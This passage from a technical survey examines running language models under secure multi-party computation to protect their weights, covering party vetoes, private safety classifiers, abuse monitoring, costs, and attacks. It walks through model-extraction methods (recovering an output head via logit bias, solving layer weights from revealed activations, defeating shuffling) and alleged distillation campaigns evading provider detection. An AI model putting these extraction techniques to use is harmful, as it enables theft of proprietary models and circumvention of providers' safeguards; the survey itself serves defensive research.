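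The nearest thing to a demonstration since then is FedSEI, which Seo, Catak and colleagues built for organisations that each own a trained model (*Federated Inference*, 2026). The owners split their models additively among several computing parties. These parties run all the models on a client's secret-shared query and combine the predictions, so nobody sees what any single model predicted. Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) support payments and auditing. But FedSEI is meant to improve predictions and reward the owners for taking part, not to let anyone block a dangerous use.

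*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) also describes a system in which no computing party holds the weights, but the model is tiny by comparison. The servers compute only w · x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the client does the rest. The client sends the servers their shares of the weights along with its data. A client that kept all those shares could presumably rebuild the model and run it without the servers, so the servers could do little to prevent unauthorised use by refusing requests.

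The technical part of a veto already exists for language models. SecureRouter and Mosformer place shares of the weights on servers outside the owner's control, and the computation stops if one of those servers stops. Their tests covered speed and accuracy, but not what happens when a server's operator objects to a run. There seems to be no published trial in which separate institutions hold shares of a capable language model and decide which uses to allow. Such a trial could show how long approval takes and what the parties do when they disagree.

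### Consenting to a prompt that nobody can read

If the prompt is secret, a party that agrees to a run knows little about it. The party knows the time, the model version and, if users sign their requests, which account sent the request. It can also see roughly how long the prompt and the answer are, because the size of the matrices depends on the number of tokens. This is enough to count runs, enforce a quota or reject an unknown account, but not to tell a question about storing a vaccine from one about making a pathogen more infectious.

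The parties could check the content without reading it by running a classifier under MPC. They would give it the shares of the prompt and reveal only the result. They could also keep the result secret by encoding it as 1 for allowed and 0 for forbidden, then multiplying the answer by it. A forbidden request would then return only zeros, and no party would know the request had been blocked.

This adds a second model to every query. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, which is about the size one might choose for a classifier, on two servers, each with a fast graphics processor. Processing a 128-token text took 1.15 seconds and required 0.9 gigabytes of communication and 13.7 gigabytes of one-time keys, which the dealer had prepared beforehand. A 512-token text took 5.3 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes of communication. Both servers could read the weights in these tests. That would be a weakness for a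 safety classifier, because an intruder on one server could copy the classifier and privately try different wordings until one got past it.

An intruder who controls one server could also change the classifier's verdict. Under a semi-honest protocol, a server can flip a secret yes-or-no result by flipping its own share of it, so the check needs the same authentication codes as the rest of the computation. The classifier's mistakes would also be hard to catch, because no person can look at a borderline prompt, and the parties would not find out that harmless requests were being blocked unless users complained and revealed what they had asked.

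The other way to judge content is to let the parties read the prompts. MPC can hide the weights without hiding the prompts, so an owner worried only about theft doesn't need the parties to approve requests they can't read. Each party could run its own filter at ordinary speed and refuse a request based on its content. Readable prompts also simplify the protocol slightly, because each server can pick a token's row directly from its share of the embedding table instead of multiplying the whole table by a secret vector. The row's values stay secret.

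Users would then have to trust every party with their questions, which a hospital or a law firm might not accept. If the parties could also read the answers, they could build up the large collection of prompts and answers that a rival needs to train an imitation. The servers can prevent this by keeping the answers as shares and feeding each new token back into the model as shares. In a conversation, though, the user's software often sends earlier answers back as part of the next prompt, so the parties would see them unless the servers also kept the earlier turns as shares.

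### Abuse monitoring

Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their FuseFSS paper that more efficient private inference could make it easier to use powerful models without revealing inputs to the provider, which may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention. They suggest authenticated access, rate limits and auditing of outputs at authorised endpoints, where the system deliberately reveals the results. They prefer these measures to inspecting private prompts during the computation.

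The problem is more serious for secret weights than for the public weights that FuseFSS assumes by default. A user can avoid monitoring of a public model by downloading it and running it themselves, but a secret model is available only through the service, so a check there is much harder to avoid.

Authenticated access and rate limits work as well under MPC as they do elsewhere. Whether outputs can be audited depends on who combines the shares of the answer. If a hospital's gateway combines them before passing the answer to a doctor, the hospital can inspect it. If the user's software combines them, as in SecureRouter, the answer can only be audited on the user's machine, where a malicious user can switch the audit off.

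### Recovering a layer from the answers

A user with a valid account who stays within every usage limit can still learn about the model from its answers. MPC leaves those answers almost unchanged, and its secrecy guarantee does not cover them.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output head, a model's final matrix, from commercial models that they could only query.

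The attack works because there are far more scores than activations. Suppose a model has only two final activations, a and b, and four tokens with these scores:

- Token 1: a
- Token 2: b
- Token 3: a + b
- Token 4: 2a − b

An attacker who sees only the scores for many prompts will notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Two numbers therefore determine all four scores, so the model has two final activations. The attacker also knows how each score depends on those numbers, which is what the output head specifies.

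The model might actually store a + b and a − b, with a different matrix that produces the same scores. No set of answers would let the attacker distinguish these versions, so the attacker recovers the matrix only up to this kind of mixing.

LLaMA-7B has 4,096 final activations, so after about 4,096 different prompts, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier lists. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, that model's number of final activations.

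Commercial services did not return every score, so an attacker had to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a number, called a "logit bias", to the score of any token. Suppose an attacker adds 20 to the score of a rare token, and the service then reports a log-probability of −0.1 for that token and −3.1 for the token the model usually ranks first. The rare token's score is 3 higher with the bias, so it is 17 lower without it. An attacker can boost four tokens at a time, comparing each with the usual top token, until they have scores for the whole vocabulary.

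With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix from two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. For a version of GPT-3.5, they found only the number of final activations, for about $200, and estimated that extracting the whole matrix would cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the numbers were right.

Recovering the output head is far from stealing a model, because it contains only a small part of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because nonlinear functions are an obstacle. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of losing the output head.

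### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The paper suggests defences such as removing the logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or refusing requests that use both a bias and log-probabilities. The last of these makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Milder restrictions do not stop the attack. One version needs only the top token's log-probability and a bias of either 0 or −1. Another needs no probabilities and instead adjusts the biases until a different token comes out on top, recovering each score with an average of 3.7 queries.

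The restrictions seem to have tightened slowly. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's interface still let users find any token's log-probability with the logit bias. By July 2026, most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model had produced and no longer accepted a bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

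Finlayson and colleagues also examined how much of the remaining ambiguity an attacker could remove. Most models normalise their activations just before the output head, which places them on a sphere. The output head's matrix then stretches and rotates that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who worked out the ellipse's shape would learn more of the final layer's parameters. Finlayson and colleagues worked it out for a model with a million weights and 64 final activations. But the time needed grows with the sixth power of the number of activations. LLaMA-7B has 64 times as many, so fitting its ellipse would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as long. They know of no faster method but cannot rule one out.

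Attackers can still estimate a model's size under the newer restrictions. Ellis and colleagues sent models prompts that mixed scripts, emoji and Braille, which made the next token almost random. They repeated the prompts until they had log-probabilities for many of the same tokens on every prompt, and used these to fill in a table like the one in the 2024 attack. They estimated the number of layers by timing responses to long prompts, since a deeper model takes longer.

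On 32 public models, the attack's estimates of the number of activations were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, and it took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $400,000. The attack recovers no weights. MPC would not remove the timing signal, because a deeper model takes longer under MPC too. However, the attacker would have to work out the relationship between depth and time again.

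An MPC service can easily reveal more than these commercial interfaces do. In SecureRouter and similar designs, the user's software puts the final scores together, so the user gets a complete list of scores with each generated token. Carlini and colleagues used an interface like that only as a warm-up, because they knew of no commercial model that offered one. With complete lists, an attacker needs no logit bias, and slightly more than 4,096 tokens of output, about the length of a long magazine article, could be enough to recover LLaMA-7B's output head up to mixing.

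*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that anyone with the full list of next-token probabilities can also recover the final activations that produced it, again up to an unknown linear transformation.

The servers can solve this by choosing the token under MPC and sending the user only that token, although the extra comparisons make answers slower. An owner who wants to protect the weights should insist on this step, which a designer who cares mainly about the user's privacy has little reason to include.

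### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A rival can copy a model's capabilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique for developers to use on their own models, but using it on a provider's model is a breach of contract if the provider's terms forbid it.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

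The advisory alleges that the companies avoided detection by spreading requests over official interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get round regional restrictions. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another, and the companies tested the quality of the answers to see whether the provider had started to degrade them.

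eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as lacking any factual or legal basis. At least one detail in the advisory also looks wrong, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. But other reports support the general picture. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack on Gemini with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

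None of this required access to the weights, so MPC would not have prevented it. But a distilled model differs from a stolen one. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some task, from attacks that aim for fidelity, where it gives the same answer as the original to every input. Distillation usually aims for accuracy.

| | Copied weights | Copied behaviour |
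|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Enough shares, or one readable copy | Many answers, a model to train and computing power to train it |
| What the attacker gets | The original model, with all its abilities | A different model that resembles the original on the tasks the queries covered |
| Can the owner interrupt it? | Only before the theft is complete | At any point while the attacker is collecting answers |
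| Does MPC help? | Yes, while no more than t parties are compromised | No |

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a similar distinction in an April 2026 memo. He said that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of US models this way, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copied abilities may not hold up as detection of distillation improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An imperfect copy may still be enough for an attacker. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies spent much less time and money developing their models.

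The parties also can't control a distilled copy. They can veto only runs of the model whose shares they hold. Whoever trains the copy has all its weights in readable form and can run it without anyone's consent.

### Defences that still apply

MPC does not prevent copying through outputs, so the owner needs the same defences as any other provider. Some of these defences work without reading the prompts, while others conflict with keeping prompts secret.

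Rate limits work even when prompts are secret, because the parties only have to count them. But rate limits are weak on their own. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which many honest customers would exceed. With a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account per day, 24,000 accounts could make 16 million exchanges in 16 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to each person or company rather than each account, so the provider has to check who its customers are. Proxies and resellers make that difficult, since the provider may see only the reseller.

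Without reading any prompts, the provider can see several of the warning signs that the NSA, CISA and FBI list. They include usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large company. But eSecurity Planet notes that legitimate business customers produce some of the same signals, so high volume alone doesn't prove misuse. The provider has to compare accounts, payments and networks, and look for behaviour such as repeated attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If prompts are secret, the provider can't look for that behaviour unless the parties run the check under MPC.

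The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. Parties running MPC could do this without reading the prompt, for instance by switching a suspicious account to a weaker model. They would all have to agree to the switch, because otherwise their checks would flag it as tampering. If the suspicion is wrong, a customer gets worse answers without knowing why.

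Returning less detailed outputs is the most effective defence against the recovery of exact weights. A service that returns only the chosen token, without log-probabilities, and does not let users set a logit bias blocks every version of the 2024 attack described here. Withholding the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, also makes distillation less rewarding. But the answers must still be useful to customers, which also makes them good training data.

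The agencies' final recommendation is that providers, cloud companies and resellers share information, because a campaign spread across several of them may look harmless to each. In April, Kratsios's memo had promised government help with this and with coordination between companies, but Lawfare called the specific commitments underwhelming. Organisations that jointly run a model under MPC would find it easier to compare records, since they all take part in every query.

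## What does it cost to run a language model this way?

With the fastest current protocols and good graphics processors, two servers can run a model with 7 billion weights over a short prompt in several seconds, while an ordinary server takes a fraction of a second. A long answer would take the two servers minutes or hours, and each token would require more than a gigabyte of single-use random data.

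### What to measure

Researchers usually lead with a single running time, which can leave out most of the cost. An owner comparing systems needs at least six things:

- Delay: how long the user waits for the first token of the answer, and for each token after that.
- Data: how much the servers send each other.
- Rounds: how many times the servers have to stop and wait for each other's messages.
- Preprocessing: how long the one-time material takes to make and deliver, and how much space it fills.
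- Hardware: how many machines the system needs, and how much memory and network capacity each one has.
- Accuracy: how far the model's answers get worse.

The usual headline figure is the "online" time, which starts when the query arrives and assumes that the preprocessing material is already in place.

### The FuseFSS measurements

Ma and colleagues published some of the most detailed recent figures in June 2026. They used two servers, each with one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, and ran one query at a time. They assumed that the servers were semi-honest and didn't collude. They ran each test five times and reported the median of the last four runs.

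| Model | Weights | Tokens in the prompt | Online time | Data each server sends | One-time keys | Time to make the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 128 | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB | 1.0 s |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 128 | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB | 65.7 GB | 4.4 s |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 16 | 5.6 s | Not reported | 69.0 GB | 3.9 s |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 8.9 s | Not reported | 134.2 GB | 5.1 s |
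| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 16 | 6.2 s | Not reported | 83.1 GB | 4.3 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64 | 10.6 s | Not reported | 160.0 GB | 6.6 s |

The online times exclude making and sending the keys. A dealer can make the keys for 64 tokens on LLaMA-7B in 5.1 seconds, but sending those keys, which total 134 GB, over a 10-gigabit link would take nearly two minutes, 12 times as long as the run itself.

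It isn't clear whether these runs kept the weights secret. Ma and colleagues treat weights as public unless they state otherwise, which they don't for any of these runs. But the key sizes suggest that the servers did the extra work that secret weights require. For LLaMA-7B, the keys grow by 1.3 to 1.4 GB with each additional token, and extrapolating back to zero tokens leaves about 48 GB. That is roughly the space needed for 8-byte masks on the 6.5 billion weights in the model's layers, and public weights need no masks. FuseFSS probably inherited the masks from the older system Sigma, which masks the weights, because it replaces only Sigma's nonlinear protocols. The times are therefore a reasonable guide to how long inference takes with secret weights, even if the servers in these tests could read the weights.

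FuseFSS's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary version's on 13 combinations of model and task. Approximations that need less computation can reduce accuracy much more. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) tried several on a small coding model that normally solved 61% of a set of programming problems. It solved 31.7% with a quadratic formula in place of its activation function, and none with quadratic versions of softmax.

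### Slower networks

The link between the servers in these tests must have been very fast. GPT-Neo's servers spent about half a second sending and receiving, which implies more than 7 gigabytes per second in each direction. To estimate the time on slower links, Ma and colleagues use the formula

T = C + 2B/W + R × L

where C is the computing time, B is the data each server sends, W is the speed of the link, R is the number of rounds and L is the time a message and its reply take. They give projections only for BERT models. The table splits up their totals for BERT-base with 128 tokens.

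| | Measured | 1 GB/s, 0.5 ms | 400 MB/s, 4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.02 s | 1.02 s | 1.02 s |
| Sending data | 0.13 s, including waiting | 1.78 s | 4.46 s |
| Waiting for replies | | 0.56 s | 4.46 s |
| Total | 1.15 s | 3.36 s | 9.94 s |

The waiting times imply about 1,100 rounds of communication for BERT-base, or 93 for each of its 12 layers. The projections for BERT-large also imply 93 for each of its 24 layers. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, typical of servers on different continents, the rounds alone would take 78 seconds for BERT-base. More bandwidth wouldn't shorten this, because the servers would spend the time waiting for signals to travel.

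This makes it expensive to separate the parties, because servers in different countries would spend most of their time idle.

### Reading 128 tokens and writing 128 tokens

A single pass over a 128-token prompt produces one new token. The servers can process all the prompt's tokens together because the whole prompt is available from the start, but they must generate the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before it. A 128-token answer therefore takes 128 passes.

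Writing tokens one at a time takes much longer than processing the same number in a single pass, because much of the time a pass takes doesn't depend on the number of tokens. LLaMA-7B took only 1.6 times as long for 64 tokens as for 16. Extrapolating from Ma and colleagues' three prompt lengths (16, 32 and 64 tokens) gives about 16 seconds for a pass over 128 tokens and nearly 5 seconds for a pass over one. Writing 128 tokens would then take about 10 minutes. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would take more than 13 hours.

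These figures may be somewhat too high. In the LLaMA runs, the servers streamed the keys from main memory to the graphics processors, so moving masks for the weights probably took up part of those 5 seconds. Servers with enough graphics memory could keep the masks there, but they would still have to wait for each other. LLaMA-7B's layers differ somewhat from BERT's, but at BERT's 93 rounds per layer, its 32 layers would need about 3,000 rounds. With a delay of 4 milliseconds per round, the servers would wait about 12 seconds per token, or 25 minutes for 128 tokens.

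Rathee and colleagues also point out that protocols can multiply matrices efficiently while processing the prompt, when the servers multiply each weight matrix by a whole matrix of activations, with one row per token. While generating the answer, the servers multiply each weight matrix by a single row, and that efficiency is lost. In the two fastest arrangements they studied (three servers, or two servers with a dealer), nonlinear functions and truncation took over 88% of the time for a 2,048-token prompt, but ordinary multiplication became the bottleneck during generation.

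*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) addresses token-by-token generation in the two-party setting. One general remedy is to have a small public model predict the next few tokens and the secret model check them all in one pass, which saves a pass for each correct prediction. Another is to process many users' tokens together in the same rounds. This lets the servers answer more people per hour, but doesn't shorten anyone's wait or reduce the keys needed for each token.

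### Earlier systems and ordinary inference

In 2023, Dong and colleagues' secure multi-party computation system, Puma, took around 5 minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. Puma was still about twice as fast as MPCFormer, an earlier system.

A year later, Gupta and colleagues used Sigma to run a 128-token prompt through Llama2-7B in 23 seconds, sending 12 GB, and through Llama2-13B in 38 seconds, sending 19 GB. These times exclude preprocessing. Each party had an A6000 graphics processor and a terabyte of main memory, and a 9.4-gigabit link connected them. Llama2-13B still seems to be the largest dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with published times under standard MPC. The largest model in the 2026 tests of FuseFSS had 8 billion weights.

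BumbleBee, published in 2025, involves only the client and the model's provider, so the model's owner doesn't have to trust a dealer or third server. The provider's server still holds readable weights. BumbleBee uses homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications. When Ma and colleagues ran it on ordinary processors, GPT-2 took 287 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 1.07 seconds for FuseFSS. They caution that the two are not directly comparable because the hardware and protocols differ.

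In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a LLaMA-7B query took 0.37 seconds without protection and 27 seconds with Sigma, 73 times as long. Sigma used two graphics processors, so it needed about 150 times as much processor time. The gap is probably wider when the model writes answers, since an ordinary server with a similar processor can produce dozens of tokens per second from a model this size.

*PermLLM* reports generating one token every 3 seconds from a model with 6 billion weights over a realistic long-distance link, but it reaches that speed by computing some functions on activations that are shuffled but still readable.

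### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models keep running costs down by using only a few of their components, or experts, for each token. MPC makes this difficult because the choice of expert depends on the token, so revealing that choice to a server would leak information about the prompt. The simplest solution, running every expert and discarding the unwanted results, eliminates the saving.

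In *SecMoE*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a faster way for a client and a provider to run a chosen expert without revealing to the provider which one it is. The two first compute a secret list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The provider receives this list in encrypted form, multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, and the two then run only that expert. With this method, a model 63 times as large took 15.2 times as long to run. Shen and colleagues report that SecMoE was between 1.3 and 16.1 times as fast as BumbleBee and an earlier system, Iron.

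In their design the provider still holds readable weights, and they tested only models that use one expert per token.

Servers that hold the weights as shares could use a similar trick. They could multiply the token's activations by the secret 1 or 0 for each expert, run the matrix multiplications for all the experts, and add up the results before applying the nonlinear function. The traffic would grow only modestly, but the servers would do the arithmetic for every expert, so a model that normally uses 3% of its expert weights for each token would use all of them.

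*CipherGenome* (2026) reaches a larger size by not hiding the weights. It runs a model for genetic sequences with 24 layers of eight experts each, or about 14.5 billion expert weights. The servers compute on the client's encrypted data, but they hold the experts' weights in public form and can see which expert each job uses. Protecting the weights is explicitly outside the paper's scope, so the model's size is little evidence of how large a model with secret weights could be.

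### An estimate for a busy service

A rough calculation shows what a million tokens would require. It makes these assumptions:

- The model is the size of LLaMA-7B and runs on two semi-honest servers with a dealer.
- Every prompt has 64 tokens, and the keys take up as much space as in Ma and colleagues' tests. Their 134 GB is taken as the total for both servers. If it is the amount for each server, the storage figures double.
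- About 48 GB of the keys consists of masks for the weights. The servers either replace these masks for every pass, as FuseFSS does, or prepare them once and reuse them.
- The servers exchange as much data per token as in Gupta and colleagues' test of Llama2-7B: 12 GB for 128 tokens, or 94 MB per token in each direction.
- Text that the model writes needs about 1.3 GB of keys per token on top of the masks, as a short prompt does.

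| One million tokens | Masks for the weights | One-time material |
|---|---|---|
| Read in 64-token prompts | New for every pass | 2,100 TB |
| Read in 64-token prompts | Reused | 1,350 TB |
| Written one at a time | New for every pass | 49,000 TB |
| Written one at a time | Reused | 1,300 TB, or more for long texts |

The servers would also send each other about 94 TB in each direction.

On a 10-gigabit link, that exchange would take 21 hours, and delivering 1,350 TB of keys would take more than 12 days. At that rate, one link could supply enough keys for about 80,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a novel. A dealer can make the keys shortly before the servers need them, so the service doesn't have to store them all at once, but it still has to deliver them.

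At a purely illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte, data transfers alone would cost about $15,000 per million tokens. RAND's 2024 figure for ordinary inference was under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 per million. Transfers within one data centre are much cheaper, but that puts the parties in the same place. Protected modules like those Xue and colleagues propose would remove the need for delivery.

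The estimate leaves out protection against malicious parties, which would add to these costs.

### Why the figures don't simply scale up

An owner can't scale these numbers up to a frontier model just by adding machines in proportion to its size. The first difficulty is memory. A trillion weights take 2 TB on an ordinary server. Under MPC, each of the two servers holds an 8-byte share of every weight, plus an 8-byte masked copy if it reuses masks. With both, each server needs 16 TB, or about 80 accelerators with 200 GB of memory each, before counting activations or keys. Accelerators are also designed for short numbers, so they have to split each 64-bit multiplication into several smaller ones.

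Long prompts increase both communication and running time, because attention compares each token with the tokens before it. When Ma and colleagues lengthened GPT-2's prompt from 128 to 512 tokens, communication grew 5.8-fold, to 4.5 GB. Rathee and colleagues found that running time grew faster than prompt length once prompts reached about 1,024 tokens. They estimated that a 7-billion-weight model would need 6.5 minutes and 240 GB of communication to produce its first token from a prompt of that length. People now routinely give frontier models prompts many times longer.

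Larger models usually also have more layers, which the servers must process in order. Doubling the number of machines speeds up the arithmetic within a layer but does not reduce the 93 rounds each layer needs.

Adding parties is also difficult. In their work on packed sharing, Zhang and colleagues note that most MPC protocols for deep learning support at most four parties. When they reran an earlier protocol designed for larger groups, it ran out of memory on VGG16, an image-recognition network with roughly 140 million weights.

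The usual ways of speeding up models may also help less under encryption. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in BERT-base, three large matrix multiplications late in each layer take 73% of the time in ordinary inference but only 34% under encryption, where softmax and the earlier steps take a much larger share. Ordinary systems save time by dropping unimportant tokens just before those three multiplications. Cai and colleagues drop them before softmax instead, which made some runs up to 4.47 times as fast without reducing accuracy.

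### Training is harder still

Running a model takes one forward pass through its layers for each step. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimiser then updates the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, divides by a square root for every weight at every training step, which means 7 billion such operations per step for a model the size of LLaMA-7B. Normalisation during inference needs only a few per token and layer.

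Training also rules out the most useful optimization, which is reusing the same mask on the weights. If the servers reused a mask after an update, both would see exactly how much each weight had changed. They therefore need new masks after every step, and each server has to send 56 GB to open the newly masked weights of a 7-billion-weight model. Training also often requires changes to a weight much smaller than 1/4,096, which is the smallest change possible in fixed-point numbers with 12 fractional bits.

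Training repeats all of this at every step. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on about a trillion tokens. At 1.3 GB of one-time material per token, the forward passes alone would use more than a billion terabytes.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on small adjustments to trained models. *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) uses prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a short list of numbers to place in front of each prompt. Prompt tuning normally still requires a backward pass through the whole model, but SecP-Tuning uses only forward passes, with the data's owner and the server exchanging results. It also replaces softmax attention with an approximation that is more efficient under MPC.

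Luo and colleagues report that this was about 12 times as fast as fine-tuning all the weights under MPC and 16 times as fast as ordinary prompt tuning under MPC, with 17 and 20 times less communication, respectively. The tuned models did about as well as models tuned with ordinary prompt tuning on several tasks with few examples. But these gains are relative to very slow methods, and they apply only to adapting a model, which is a tiny part of creating one. Gupta and colleagues mention a result for training from scratch under MPC, but it is for image-recognition networks, where softmax took 92% of the training time in some cases.

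Labs will probably train their models with readable weights for the foreseeable future, so MPC could protect a model only after training. The training cluster would need some other defence.

### Does the overhead rule the method out?

Many researchers in the field think MPC is impractical for large language models for now. In 2024, Rathee and colleagues called secure inference impractical for modern language models. Cai and colleagues say the same of systems that take more than 1,000 seconds to run BERT-base on a single input over a long-distance network. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider MPC hard to scale to large models because it requires so much communication and computation. They propose encrypting the weight file and releasing the keys only to authorised users. This adds little overhead, but the weights become readable again whenever someone runs the model.

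Others point out that the systems have improved quickly. Puma took 5 minutes to produce a token in 2023, and FuseFSS took 5.6 seconds in 2026. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with homomorphic encryption and reports average speeds 9.8 times those of BOLT, a 2024 system, and 2.1 times those of BumbleBee.

This trend is less encouraging than it looks because it reflects changes that researchers can't repeat. Between Puma and FuseFSS, they moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors and from three servers to two servers with a dealer, and they stopped counting the preparation in the headline time. On the same hardware, FuseFSS ran the two Llama models only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast as Sigma, its predecessor from two years earlier. Ordinary inference also keeps getting faster, and frontier models keep growing.

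Owners can also reduce the work done under MPC. If a company fine-tunes only the upper half of a public model, the weights in the lower half are already public. In Rathee and colleagues' design, the user's machine runs that half without MPC, which roughly halves the work under MPC. With further changes to the model, Rathee and colleagues made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast, typically keeping over 90% of the model's performance. A lab that trained its whole model from scratch has no public layers to run outside MPC.

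MPC is better suited to queries that are rare and valuable enough to justify the wait. Gupta and colleagues argue that several uses can tolerate a 73-fold overhead in return for strong privacy. Short answers also help. A model that reads a document and returns a single verdict needs only one pass, so a wait of a minute might be acceptable.

Secure multi-party computation protects the weights only if the lab never runs the model any other way. If the lab also serves the model from ordinary servers, a thief can copy the readable weights there. The lab would have to reserve the model for the slow service and give up the income, research and internal use it would get from running the model at full speed.

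## Do faster schemes that reveal intermediate values still protect the weights?

Nonlinear layers such as softmax and GELU take up most of the time when a model runs under MPC. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put their share at 75% to 90%. Some systems avoid most of this work by letting one party see the activations and compute the nonlinear layers on them directly. The weights stay hidden, but someone who sees enough activations can calculate them. The usual defence is to shuffle the activations, but this failed when Li and colleagues tested it on two small models.

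### How the shortcut works

Li and colleagues call the shortcut linear-only encryption. It usually involves two parties, the user's machine and the model's provider, which multiply matrices on shares as before. At each nonlinear layer, the provider sends its shares of the activations to the user's machine. That machine adds them to its own shares to recover the activations in readable form, applies the nonlinear function, splits the results into new shares and returns one set to the provider.

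This takes two rounds of communication, however complicated the function is. It also needs no approximations, so the answers don't get worse. Over a fast link with a 10-millisecond delay, the system in *PermLLM* took 0.12 seconds for one large transformer layer, while Puma took 11.45 seconds.

The drawback is that the user's machine has both the input and the output of a matrix multiplication. It computes the input in one nonlinear layer and receives the output so that it can compute the next nonlinear layer.

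Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four secret weights, a, b, c and d:

y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂

y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

In one query, the inputs 1 and 2 produce the outputs 4 and 5. In another, the inputs 3 and 1 produce 7 and 0. The first output gives two equations:

a + 2b = 4

3a + b = 7

Only a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy both. The second output gives c + 2d = 5 and 3c + d = 0. Solving these gives c = −1 and d = 3, so the user now has the whole layer.

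Solving for the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 queries with independent inputs, and each query provides equations for every layer. Early systems tried to prevent this by capping the number of queries or using Bayesian networks, whose weights vary at random. According to Li and colleagues, later work showed that neither was enough.

### The shuffling defence

More recent systems shuffle the activations before revealing them. The provider picks a new random order for every query and keeps it secret. GELU treats each number separately, so the user's machine can apply it to a shuffled list, and the provider can restore the order afterwards. Softmax and normalisation combine the numbers in a row, but the order within the row doesn't affect the calculation, so shuffling within a row works for them too.

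The systems' designers argue that nobody could guess the order. Even 100 numbers have 100! possible orderings, a 158-digit number, and language models have hundreds or thousands of activations per token. For 4,096 activations, *PermLLM* puts the count above 2⁴³²⁵⁰. It also cites earlier studies that found almost no statistical relationship between a shuffled list and the original.

*PermLLM* does not present this as a proof, and it names its "non-standard security assumption" as its main limitation. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which combines secret sharing with permutation, also concedes that permutation can't directly achieve theoretical security. It relies instead on experiments in which three known attacks recovered almost nothing from shuffled activations, but those attacks were designed for activations in their normal order. The number of possible orderings shows only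 how long it would take to guess the right one, which doesn't matter if an attacker doesn't need to guess.

### Matching the activations across queries

Li and colleagues found a way to do that in May 2026. The attacker is an ordinary user who follows the protocol and sends the same prompt repeatedly.

The activations should be identical each time, but many protocols introduce a tiny random error when they truncate numbers after a multiplication. With 18 fractional bits, the error is about 0.000004. Two runs might therefore produce these lists, with the error exaggerated here:

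- First run: 2.5177, 0.8310, −1.2046
- Second run: −1.2045, 2.5177, 0.8311

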